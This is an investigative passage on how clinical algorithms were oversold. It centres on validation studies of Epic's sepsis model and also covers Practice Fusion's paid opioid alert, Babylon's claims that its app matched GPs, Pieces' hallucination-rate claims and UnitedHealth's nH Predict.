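The researchers sensibly ran the model silently before switching on the alerts, but they had no comparison group, so any other change at the hospital between the two periods could have contributed to the result. The choice of patients could also have distorted it. If the project made staff more watchful in general, they may have treated the sickest patients before the score reached 5. Those patients would then drop out of the group, and the death rate among the rest would fall even if nobody benefited. Cull and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients and called their study "hypothesis generating", but Epic had presented it less cautiously.

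Epic's statement gave no study design for Yale. A 7% drop in deaths is also very hard to distinguish from chance. If 15% of sepsis patients died beforehand, the drop would be about one fewer death per hundred patients, and researchers would need roughly 18,000 patients in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Other hospitals reported larger improvements. Epic's 2019 article featured Lee Health in Florida. Epic's *Reducing Sepsis Mortality by 18% Using Machine Learning* is about North Oaks Health System, and its *UnityPoint Health Saves Lives with Better Sepsis Detection and Treatment in Pregnancy* includes a figure for adult patients. Ochsner Health in New Orleans reported its results in an award submission to HIMSS (2024), a health technology society.

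| Hospital group | Reported result | The comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Health | Mortality down 20% since 2015 | Starts about two years before Epic launched the model | Epic |
| North Oaks | Sepsis mortality down 18%, antibiotics 30 minutes sooner | Before and after, no further design | Epic |
| UnityPoint | An estimated 190 lives saved | Hospital also refined its sepsis care path | Epic |
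| Ochsner | Risk-adjusted deaths from primary sepsis down nearly 20% in a year, 112 lives saved | Hospital paired the model with virtual nursing support | HIMSS |

Hospitals that take sepsis seriously tend to change many things at once. SSM Health, which includes Saint Louis University Hospital, listed Epic's tool alongside staff education, a campaign to reduce mortality, and a team for coding and documentation. Several of these other measures might save lives without the software.

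A hospital's sepsis death rate can also fall without the hospital saving more patients. For example, a hospital might have 100 sepsis patients one year, of whom 20 die. The next year, 20 of 100 similar patients die, but alerts also lead doctors to diagnose 25 milder cases they would previously have recorded as ordinary infections. One of those 25 patients dies. The death rate is now 21 in 125, or 16.8%, which is 16% lower than the year before.

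Epic also chose which hospitals to write about. Suppose 300 hospitals switched on a useless model, and their sepsis death rates typically varied by 10% from year to year. Around seven of them would see a drop of 20% or more by chance, and a few such hospitals would be enough for marketing.

In a study summarised by Physician's Weekly, nine hospitals introduced an Epic sepsis tool along with education and standard order sets, and six did not. Antibiotic treatment within an hour increased by 11.7% in the nine hospitals and by 7.6% in the six, which suggests that the programme did not cause the whole increase in the nine. The differences in deaths between the groups were not statistically significant, although with 6,926 patients the study could have missed a modest benefit.

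Epic's best evidence was a randomised trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland, in which patients got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Barey said that these patients "lived longer", but the trial measured days alive and out of hospital, which combines survival with length of stay. She acknowledged the role of the pharmacists and doctors who responded to the alerts, describing "people, process and technology working in concert". A hospital that only switched the model on could not count on the same result. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government review of sepsis prediction systems in general, found no demonstrated effect on adult deaths and rated the evidence as weak.

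### STAT's reporting and the rebuild

STAT reporter Casey Ross talked to employees at several health systems for a July 2021 investigation. Some said the sepsis model routinely failed to identify patients in advance and often raised false alarms. Others said it helped patients after they refined it, which took at least a year. KFF Health News' *Costs Mount For Providers Seeking Health Workers In Short Supply* reports that Epic had 20 such algorithms by then, and that STAT found similar shortcomings in the ones that predict length of stay and missed appointments. A separate STAT analysis, mentioned in Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, found that the sepsis model's predictions had become significantly worse over time.

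In 2022 STAT obtained company documents showing that Epic had rebuilt the model. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic had begun recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before clinical use. Epic was also adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and making the model rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis.

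Epic released ESM v2 in November 2022. It replaced the single formula with gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained the new version to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage, instead of by billing codes.

Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency* quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write about exaggerated AI claims, who concluded that Epic had "walked back" its claims after years of insisting that a "plug-and-play model could save lives". "Plug-and-play" is a little unfair, because by June 2021 Epic was telling customers that its models needed "analysis and tuning". But tuning mostly meant choosing a threshold, which does not change how the model ranks patients. By recommending retraining, which does change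 the ranking, Epic accepted that one set of weights did not suit every hospital, although it had distributed ESM v1 that way for about five years.

### What Epic knew

Epic may well have believed its own results. No public document shows that its staff tested ESM v1, got a bad result and then saw managers set it aside. At IBM, by contrast, Norden's slides presented the criticisms to the managers who kept selling. Epic's published internal results are all favourable. Singh, its best-known critic, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that he disagreed with its definition of sepsis.

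The closest thing to an early warning came from UCHealth. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) examined 8,206 hospital stays from 2017. The model did better than the hospital group's existing score, but its AUROC was 0.73, below Epic's range. More worryingly, it reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test, by which time staff may already have noticed some of the patients. The researchers thought the delay might be partly because the model did not run in the emergency department.

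One of those researchers, Nicholas Bruce, worked for Epic, so at least one employee knew by February 2019 that the alerts could come late. A month later, Epic published its article about Lee Health, which credited the model with helping clinicians treat patients sooner. In 2021, Barey also cited UCHealth for having 19% fewer alerts than under its old score, but did not mention the seven hours. Bruce had put his name to a paper that anyone could read, so this was not a cover-up, but Epic's publicity left out the information about late alerts that hospitals most needed.

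Epic's validation utility could have produced results from hundreds of hospitals. If customers shared them, the company would have known more than any outside researcher about where the model failed. Epic has not disclosed collecting any such results. Those results, and the date when someone at Epic first proposed rebuilding the model, would show whether its staff found the weaknesses before June 2021 or learned of them from the Michigan study.

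## How well did the sepsis model work when outsiders tested it?

The Epic Sepsis Model became notorious because of a test by one of Epic's customers, Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Karandeep Singh and his colleagues there took the scores that the model's first version (ESM v1) had given to adults admitted between December 2018 and October 2019, then checked which of those patients had developed sepsis. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, appeared in June 2021 and covered 38,455 hospital stays.

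An alert meant a score of 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 100. The study gives the number of alerts, sepsis cases and missed cases, and subtraction fills in the rest:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised no alert for 29,775 of the 35,903 patients without sepsis, a specificity of 83%. Only 843 of the 6,971 flagged patients had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The AUROC was 0.63.

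Of the 6,971 patients the model flagged, 843 had sepsis, compared with about 460 expected in a random sample of the same size. The model therefore did better than chance, but much worse than Epic's reported AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 would lead a hospital to expect.

### The 183 patients

An alert adds little if the doctor is already treating the patient. Of the 843 septic patients whom the model flagged, 660 had received antibiotics in good time. The other 183 had not, and they are the ones an alert might have helped. They made up 7% of all the sepsis cases. (Jercich reported the 7% as a share of the patients whom clinicians had missed, but it is a share of all 2,552.)

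During the ten-and-a-half-month study, the model flagged about 150 new patients a week. About four of them were septic patients whose antibiotics were late.

Epic cited the same 183 patients in the model's defence. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* quotes a spokesperson saying that the model, used in real time, "would likely have identified 183 patients who otherwise might have been missed". Catching four more patients a week would be a real benefit for an illness this deadly, if staff acted on the alerts, but they would have had to pick out those four from about 150 flagged patients. Late antibiotics also don't prove that nobody suspected sepsis, because a doctor may order a drug promptly and the ward may give it late.

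### Why Epic's figures were higher

Much of the gap probably comes from Epic's outcome label, which relied on billing codes and on when a clinician intervened. In the University of Michigan's article about the study, Singh said that Epic had essentially built the model to "predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians". Under that label, a patient whose sepsis everybody missed counts as not having sepsis, so a low score for that patient counts as correct.

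In the Michigan study, Singh's team counted a patient as septic if the patient met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or had a diagnosis code backed by measurements showing inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. The Prisma Health study, an outside test that relied on billing codes, got a result similar to Epic's. It found an AUROC of 0.83, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

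The problem was made worse because the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders antibiotics, which raises the patient's score from 3 to 9 at the next update. At 6 pm the patient's organs start to fail, and the patient now meets the definition of sepsis. A tester who takes the highest score before 6 pm will record a success with almost four hours' warning. If the tester counts only scores from before the 2 pm order, the result is a miss, which is more accurate because the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

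Researchers call this label leakage. According to the University of Michigan, Epic's range included scores from after a clinician had intervened, and Singh's team removed some of these. Others remained because the team counted scores up to the moment a patient met the sepsis criteria, and doctors often act before then.

A second Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), measured how much this mattered in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They tested the same model three times on 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis, each time discarding more of the model's later scores. For the last test, they kept only scores from before clinicians first acted by ordering antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

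| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay, even after sepsis had begun | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before clinicians had acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The bottom row is the relevant one for an early warning, because in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. A PPV of 5% is no better than flagging patients at random when 4.9% of them have sepsis.

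The result also depended on which medical order the researchers used as the cut-off. The AUROC was 0.53 when they stopped at the first blood culture and 0.61 when they stopped at the first order for fluids. Doctors tend to order a blood culture when they strongly suspect an infection, so the model's accuracy seems to have come largely from that suspicion. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

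But leakage can't explain the whole fall. The record contains less information early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 clinical orders before treatment began, against 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. The scoring method also uses each patient's highest score, which puts septic patients at a disadvantage because they may have only a few hours to reach a high one, while patients who never develop sepsis may have days.

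Kamran and colleagues allowed for this by building a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By a rough estimate, three-fifths of Epic's drop would have occurred in any model working with so little data, and the rest looks like leakage. The 0.47 therefore makes Epic's model look a little worse than it is, but the comparison model, which had no leak, did not give useful early warnings either.

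### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study on three grounds: the threshold, the lack of tuning and the purpose of the model.

Epic told Jercich that the researchers had chosen a low threshold in a "hypothetical configuration". It said a score of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to flag many patients, and that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher threshold. Epic had some grounds for "hypothetical", since Singh's team had excluded the stays in which live alerts could have reached staff. But Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan's operations committee chose 6 for the hospital's live alerts, and that Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

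A higher threshold would not have fixed the model. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it would have stayed the same. There would have been fewer than 6,128 false alarms, but more than the 1,709 missed cases, which were already two-thirds of the total. EHRIntelligence describes another test in which researchers found that higher thresholds "amplified problems with timeliness of detection" and missed too many patients.

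Epic's stronger argument was that clinicians recognise many septic patients by themselves, and that the model exists to find the harder cases early. It also said that the model had identified patients up to four hours before clinicians did, though that figure describes the best case, not the typical one. If the model is meant to find cases early, a fair test should use only scores from before clinicians acted. Kamran and colleagues later ran that test, and it produced the model's worst result.

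Singh was generous but probably right to concede that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, given its own definition of sepsis. Epic had measured how well its scores matched the cases that doctors recognised and hospitals billed for. Its figure could not show how well the model found cases that doctors had not yet recognised, which is what a hospital buying an early warning system wants to know.

### The same model in other hospitals

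Michigan is a single health system that treats very sick patients, so the model might have done better elsewhere. It did in some places, reaching Epic's range at Prisma Health, but other hospitals got much weaker results. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a 2023 study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse at the hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

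Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each hospital from the researchers. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the model did worst where sepsis was most common. The two lowest results, 0.54 and 0.56, came from the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis. The two highest, both 0.72, came from hospitals where fewer than 5% did. It is hard to tell which patients have sepsis when most patients on a ward already have abnormal vital signs and blood results.

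Patel and colleagues pooled the results from the nine hospitals and the two Michigan studies and got an average AUROC of 0.65. Results varied a lot between hospitals, and the average probably counts some patients twice because the Michigan studies used data from the same hospital over overlapping dates. But all 11 results were below 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range.

Emergency departments were a different setting because patients arrive there without a diagnosis. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023 (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). The alert appeared in 7,183 of them. In half the cases where a septic patient got an alert, it came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

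That zero is partly a result of how the hospitals set up the alert, which appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart. The score may have crossed the threshold earlier. The paper also reports a PPV of 7.6% and a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert. The sensitivity is uncertain because the paper gives two different counts of patients who had an alert in the six hours before onset, 550 and 1,126, so the true share of all 5,433 septic patients could be 10% or 21%. The specificity of 95% sounds better than it is, because any alert that fires on only 5% of visits will not fire for about 95% of patients without sepsis, even if it fires at random.

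The number of alerts could also change quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks around each health system's first case of COVID-19. Three weeks before that case, the model would have flagged 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9%. Three weeks after it, the hospitals were down to 6,634 patients, but the model would have flagged 1,363 of them, or 21%. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many.

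Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. That could explain the higher percentage, but not the 43% rise in the number of alerts. The study did not test whether the alerts were right. COVID-19 can cause sepsis, so many may have been correct. Even correct alerts would have been hard to act on, because hospitals had designed their sepsis routines for bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't treat a virus.

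### A trial with a better result

The best evidence for ESM v1 came from the randomised trial in MetroHealth's emergency department, where patients got antibiotics sooner when staff could see the alerts. Yasir Tarabichi and his colleagues ran the trial over five months in 2019. The system showed alerts to doctors and pharmacists for one group of patients and hid them for the other, according to Case Western Reserve University, MetroHealth's academic partner. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the final analysis included 285 patients with visible alerts and 313 with hidden ones.

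Tarabichi argued that other researchers had tested the score in isolation rather than as hospitals would use it. He was right about the limits of those studies, because an AUROC doesn't measure what happens when a pharmacist gets a message and starts preparing a drug.

The trial and the Michigan studies can both be correct. The trial compared patients whose alerts staff could see with patients whose alerts were hidden, so it could not show how many septic patients never triggered an alert. An alert can also speed up treatment without telling the doctor anything new. If a doctor already suspects sepsis, an automatic message to the pharmacist could still save half an hour. A message triggered by the blood culture order might have worked just as well, without any prediction. A third group of patients, with that simpler message instead, would have shown how much the model contributed.

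In Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*, Tarabichi credited the care team, not the software, with the lives saved. "Our care team members did that," he said, adding that they were more successful with the model as part of their routine.

### The second version

ESM v2 is a better model. In the largest test so far, Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Singh and Tarabichi, whose earlier findings had conflicted, were both co-authors. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients and put it into use. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases, then compared the results.

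| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

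(The warning times cover only the cases that the model caught.)

This time, outside testing supported Epic's own figures. The company had told the researchers that the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 at its three test sites, and the outside results were both above and below that range. ESM v2 also passed the kind of test that ESM v1 had failed. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

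MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients (1.8% against 6.4%). Comparing the two sites by AUROC alone would wrongly suggest that a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts were false alarms.

The bottom row of the table reflects a choice the researchers made on Epic's advice. They ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, because such scores vary too much to be reliable. They therefore had to leave out every patient who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count, roughly 1,700 septic patients across the four systems.

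The exclusion is defensible, since nobody can give much advance warning about a patient who is already septic on arrival. But hospital staff who read "60% sensitivity" may think the model will catch 60% of their sepsis cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, the figure drops to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The drop would be largest at a hospital that is slow to run blood counts.

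The new AUROCs also can't be compared directly with the 0.63 from 2021 to judge how much the model has improved, because the studies covered different patients. The 2021 study covered only patients admitted to hospital, while the 2026 study included everyone who came to the emergency department. At Emory and MetroHealth, the median visit lasted about five hours. Including many fairly healthy visitors raises the AUROC, because it is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis.

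"Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions," a study of ESM v2 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, reported an AUROC of 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

Wong and colleagues made the fairest comparison by testing both versions on the same patients. They ran ESM v1 in the background at all four health systems, where its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value was 7% to 14%. The new version performed better at every site and every threshold.

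These tests may still favour the model because staff could see its alerts, and the study defined sepsis partly by orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order these, so a false alarm could be counted as correct. The researchers checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed since the switch to ESM v2. That is reassuring, although the hospitals had already been using alerts from ESM v1.

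The definition also leaves out any septic patient who never got cultures and antibiotics. Doctors missed these patients altogether, and an alarm would be most valuable for them. None of the statistics for ESM v2 can measure how well it finds them.

### What counts as sepsis

The Mass General Brigham researchers ran ESM v2 silently on 198,494 encounters over almost six months in 2024. They judged the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. They calculated the positive predictive value (PPV) and warning time at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms under each definition.

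| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training ESM v2 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11% | 3.4 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance by the CDC | 3,881 | 0.85 | 6% | 1.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Grading hospitals | 2,366 | 0.94 | 7% | 4.5 hours |

A salesperson could truthfully quote an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94 for the same software on the same patients, depending on the definition of sepsis. SEP-1 gives the best AUROC but a worse PPV than Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many patients meet its criteria.

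Under Sepsis-3, the model caught 82% of cases at its best-balanced threshold and flagged 21% of all encounters. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold yielded 69% of cases but flagged more than a third of all patients. The PPV did not pass 50% at any threshold. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of 60% might be a reasonable balance between alert fatigue and better decisions, and even the improved model falls well short of that.

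The researchers also repeated Kamran's test and reported no significant loss of accuracy when they kept only scores from before clinicians acted. This was to be expected, because under Sepsis-3 the evaluation already stopped at the first culture or antibiotic, so cutting the scores off at those orders removed very little. The headline AUROC of 0.89 was therefore free of most of the leakage that had inflated ESM v1's results. But when they cut the scores off at the first lactate test, which doctors often order first, the AUROC fell to 0.75, although the model's average precision rose.

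### Counting patients or counting alerts

Tuttle and colleagues tested ESM v2 at three Boston-area hospitals that had not tuned the model. Its AUROC was 0.86 when scored once per patient but 0.62 when scored hour by hour. The researchers argue that the usual method of scoring each patient once overstates the performance of a model that makes new predictions all day.

For a septic patient, that method uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, so it does not count false alarms from earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay. The median stay for these patients was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for septic patients, so most had little time to set off a false alarm.

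Other teams that scored individual predictions got better results. Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within the next 12 hours, and the Mass General Brigham study found 0.84 within eight hours. One likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay and then averaged the results. Most sepsis in their hospitals began within 12 hours of arrival, so a model can do better on a test that mixes scores from all hours by scoring new arrivals higher, even though nurses already know who has just arrived.

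The number of alerts is a problem whichever method is best. At the four health systems, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts on a patient for a while after the first, and found that doing so for eight hours cut the total substantially.

When Tuttle and colleagues applied the same eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Alerts were most common in the first two hours of a stay. If staff dismiss an early alert as a false alarm and the patient becomes septic six hours later, the silence blocks an alert that would have been correct. A hospital could instead let an alert through if the score rises well above its earlier level, but neither study tested that.

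### Do patients do better?

No randomised trial has measured ESM v2's effect on patients. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) offers weaker evidence from a health system that made Epic's model visible to staff in August 2024. Using data from before that date, the researchers predicted that 1.82% of inpatients would die in the following four months without the model. The actual figure was 1.21%. Patients also received fewer antibiotics than predicted, which is evidence against the concern that alerts lead to overtreatment.

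The fall in deaths is too large to credit to the model. It amounts to a third of *all* inpatient deaths, and sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every death from sepsis. Something else must have changed, such as the mix of patients, and without a comparison group nobody can separate the effect of that change from any benefit of the software.

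Epic now points to ESM v2 when critics cite the older results. After Patel and colleagues published their review, an Epic spokesperson said in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the reviewed studies had tested first-generation models. The spokesperson added that the current sepsis model includes tools for adapting it to each hospital, and that Epic's own guidance, like the review, calls for local validation.

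Epic was right about the sepsis studies, which had all tested ESM v1. But many hospitals were still using that version. In May 2025, Epic counted 125 organisations using ESM v1 and 78 using ESM v2. By August, the latest count in these studies, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using ESM v2, and more than 100 organisations still had ESM v1. Switching takes more work than installing ESM v1 did. Mass General Brigham had to match ESM v2's inputs to its own records and train the model on about 250,000 past encounters before starting its silent test.

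## Which other clinical systems were oversold, and by what means?

IBM promoted Watson for Oncology with studies of how often it agreed with doctors, and Epic's figures for its first sepsis model depended on which patients Epic counted as septic. Practice Fusion accepted money from a drug maker for an alert, Babylon Health tested its app on exam revision questions, and Pieces Technologies advertised an error rate that would have taken years of staff time to prove. The central question in a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, still undecided, is whether an algorithm did work that the company had promised doctors would do.

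### An alert that a drug maker paid for

Practice Fusion made electronic health record software but supported itself through drug advertising rather than software sales, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020). It also ran paid programmes with drug makers. In one, according to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020), it asked an opioid company, called "Pharma Co. X" in the settlement, for money and received nearly $1 million. In return, it created an alert that prompted doctors to prescribe that company's extended-release opioids.

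On 27 January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations by the US Justice Department. This was the department's first criminal action against a health-record company. The settlement was about 145 times what the opioid company paid, but it also covered programmes with other drug makers and an allegation that Practice Fusion had certified its software as having capabilities it lacked.

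The alert was rule-based decision support, not machine learning. People wrote its conditions and chose what it would recommend, and the software showed the message whenever a patient's record met those conditions. So the usual technical explanations for bad advice, such as unrepresentative training cases or a change in the patients, don't apply. Dorsey & Whitney report that prosecutors described the company's pain alerts as inconsistent with the guidelines of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

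Measuring sensitivity and positive predictive value would not have exposed this, because an alert could identify every patient in pain, with no false alarms, and still recommend the wrong drug. A pharmacist could have noticed the difference by comparing the advice with the guidelines, but would have needed a reason to check. In the Department of Justice announcement, Ethan Davis, a senior official in its civil division, said the department expects "honesty and candor" from vendors that claim to offer unbiased medical information.

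Watson's recommendations also reflected the preferences of Memorial Sloan Kettering, but IBM disclosed that the hospital had trained it. Unlike Pharma Co. X, the hospital did not earn more when a doctor chose one drug over another. A sponsor could influence a machine-learning system in a similar way by supplying the training cases or the literature, and that would be harder to prove because no single written rule would record it.

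### An exam made of revision questions

Babylon Health, a British company, offered an app that gave patients medical information and advice on whether they needed care, based on the symptoms they entered. The company also ran GP at Hand, a service for NHS patients. In 2018 Babylon claimed that the app's advice was "on par" with doctors' advice.

As part of its evidence, Babylon said its software had scored 81% on questions from the test that trainee GPs take, against 72% for doctors. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the test, does not publish past papers, so Babylon used publicly available example questions. In Pulse's *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is 'on par' with GPs*, the college called the claims "dubious" and said these questions were for revision and did not necessarily represent the range or standard of the real exam.

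The 72% is also ambiguous. Pulse calls it the average mark of real doctors, while MobiHealthNews' *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam* calls it the average *pass* mark over five years. If it was the pass mark, every doctor who qualified scored at least that much, and many must have scored higher. Beating it would mean the software passed, not that it did better than a typical GP.

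Babylon's other test used 100 invented cases that the company developed with the Royal College of Physicians, Stanford University and Yale New Haven Health. Four GPs played the patients. The software scored 80%, and seven primary care doctors scored between 64% and 94%. With only 100 cases, the software's true accuracy could easily be between 71% and 87%. The comparison was also generous to the software, because a score of 65% would still have fallen within the doctors' range.

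Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong, specialists in medical computing, criticised Babylon's evidence for its app in a letter to *The Lancet*. Digital Health's *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* reports their main objection, that doctors had entered the data instead of ordinary users. A real patient having a heart attack may type "indigestion" and not mention that the pain spreads to the arm, which a GP playing the patient would know to include. Babylon had therefore measured how its software performed with expert help, much as Manipal's study of Watson relied on oncology fellows to enter each case. The critics thought the app might perform "significantly worse" than the doctors. Babylon could have tested this by asking members of the public to enter their own symptoms and having a doctor examine them afterwards.

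By late 2019, people in England, the European Union, Canada, Southeast Asia and Saudi Arabia had used the symptom checker more than 1.7 million times, according to the company's figures in Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019). Wong told Undark that companies can "spin them up and change them very quickly". Even a good test of the product would therefore soon have been out of date.

Press reports in 2018 said that some of Babylon's own doctors had raised concerns about the checker's safety. In 2020 the UK's medical device regulator wrote to the oncologist David Watkins, an outside critic, that it shared his concerns. Both facts suggest that the doubts went beyond the design of one study, but they don't establish how often the app gave dangerous advice. Babylon collapsed in 2023, which is not evidence about the checker either way because companies fail for many reasons.

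### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment inside the health record. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million of these summaries. Such software can hallucinate, or write something false or misleading. A summary might list a drug the patient never took, and the next doctor might rely on it.

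Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which are the same number. In 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found such figures "likely inaccurate". His office said the figures might have deceived hospitals, including at least four major ones in Texas.

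If a severe error occurs once in every 100,000 summaries, a reviewer who checked 100,000 of them would have a 37% chance of finding none. So 100,000 summaries without a severe error would be encouraging, but they could easily come from software that was worse than advertised. Proving the claim required about 300,000 such summaries, the point at which the chance of finding no severe error at that rate falls to 5%, the usual standard in research.

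| Summaries checked | Severe errors found | Highest error rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 300 per 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 30 per 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3 per 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0 | 1 per 100,000 |
| 475,000 | 1 | 1 per 100,000 |

Pieces had produced 5.4 million summaries, more than enough for a test of 300,000. Checking them would be difficult because a reviewer has to compare each summary with the patient's record. At ten minutes per summary, the work would take 50,000 hours, or a year for 25 full-time clinicians. If reviewers caught only 80% of severe errors, they would need to check about 375,000 summaries without finding a severe error. A second AI system could do the checking faster, but the result would depend on how many errors that system missed, which somebody would have to measure by hand.

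The number of severe errors that Pieces's advertised limit allows depends on how the company counted them. If it counted errors per summary, the limit allows up to 54 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries. If it counted them per statement, and a summary contains 20 statements, the limit allows up to 1,080. The definition of "severe" could change the result even more.

Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the settlement requires Pieces either to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", and the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) notes that Pieces denies in it that it broke the state's consumer-protection law. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also complained that Paxton's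 press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, but the state can end it after one.

No court tested the investigator's conclusion of "likely inaccurate." Even so, a hospital that did the arithmetic would have had good reason to ask, before buying the product, how many summaries people had checked. Fierce Healthcare describes Pieces as backed by health systems, so a hospital that asked another for a reference might have been asking one of the company's investors.

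### When an estimate becomes a target

UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to estimate how long patients will stay in a nursing facility. The tool belongs to its subsidiary naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans cover older Americans in return for a fixed government payment per member, so each extra day a member spends in a nursing facility costs the insurer money.

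The tool estimates when a new patient will be ready to leave by comparing them with past patients. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, puts the tool's database at about six million patients.

STAT reported in 2023 that managers wanted clinical staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to an employee's average over many patients, one patient could stay three days longer than projected, but others would have to leave earlier than projected to offset it.

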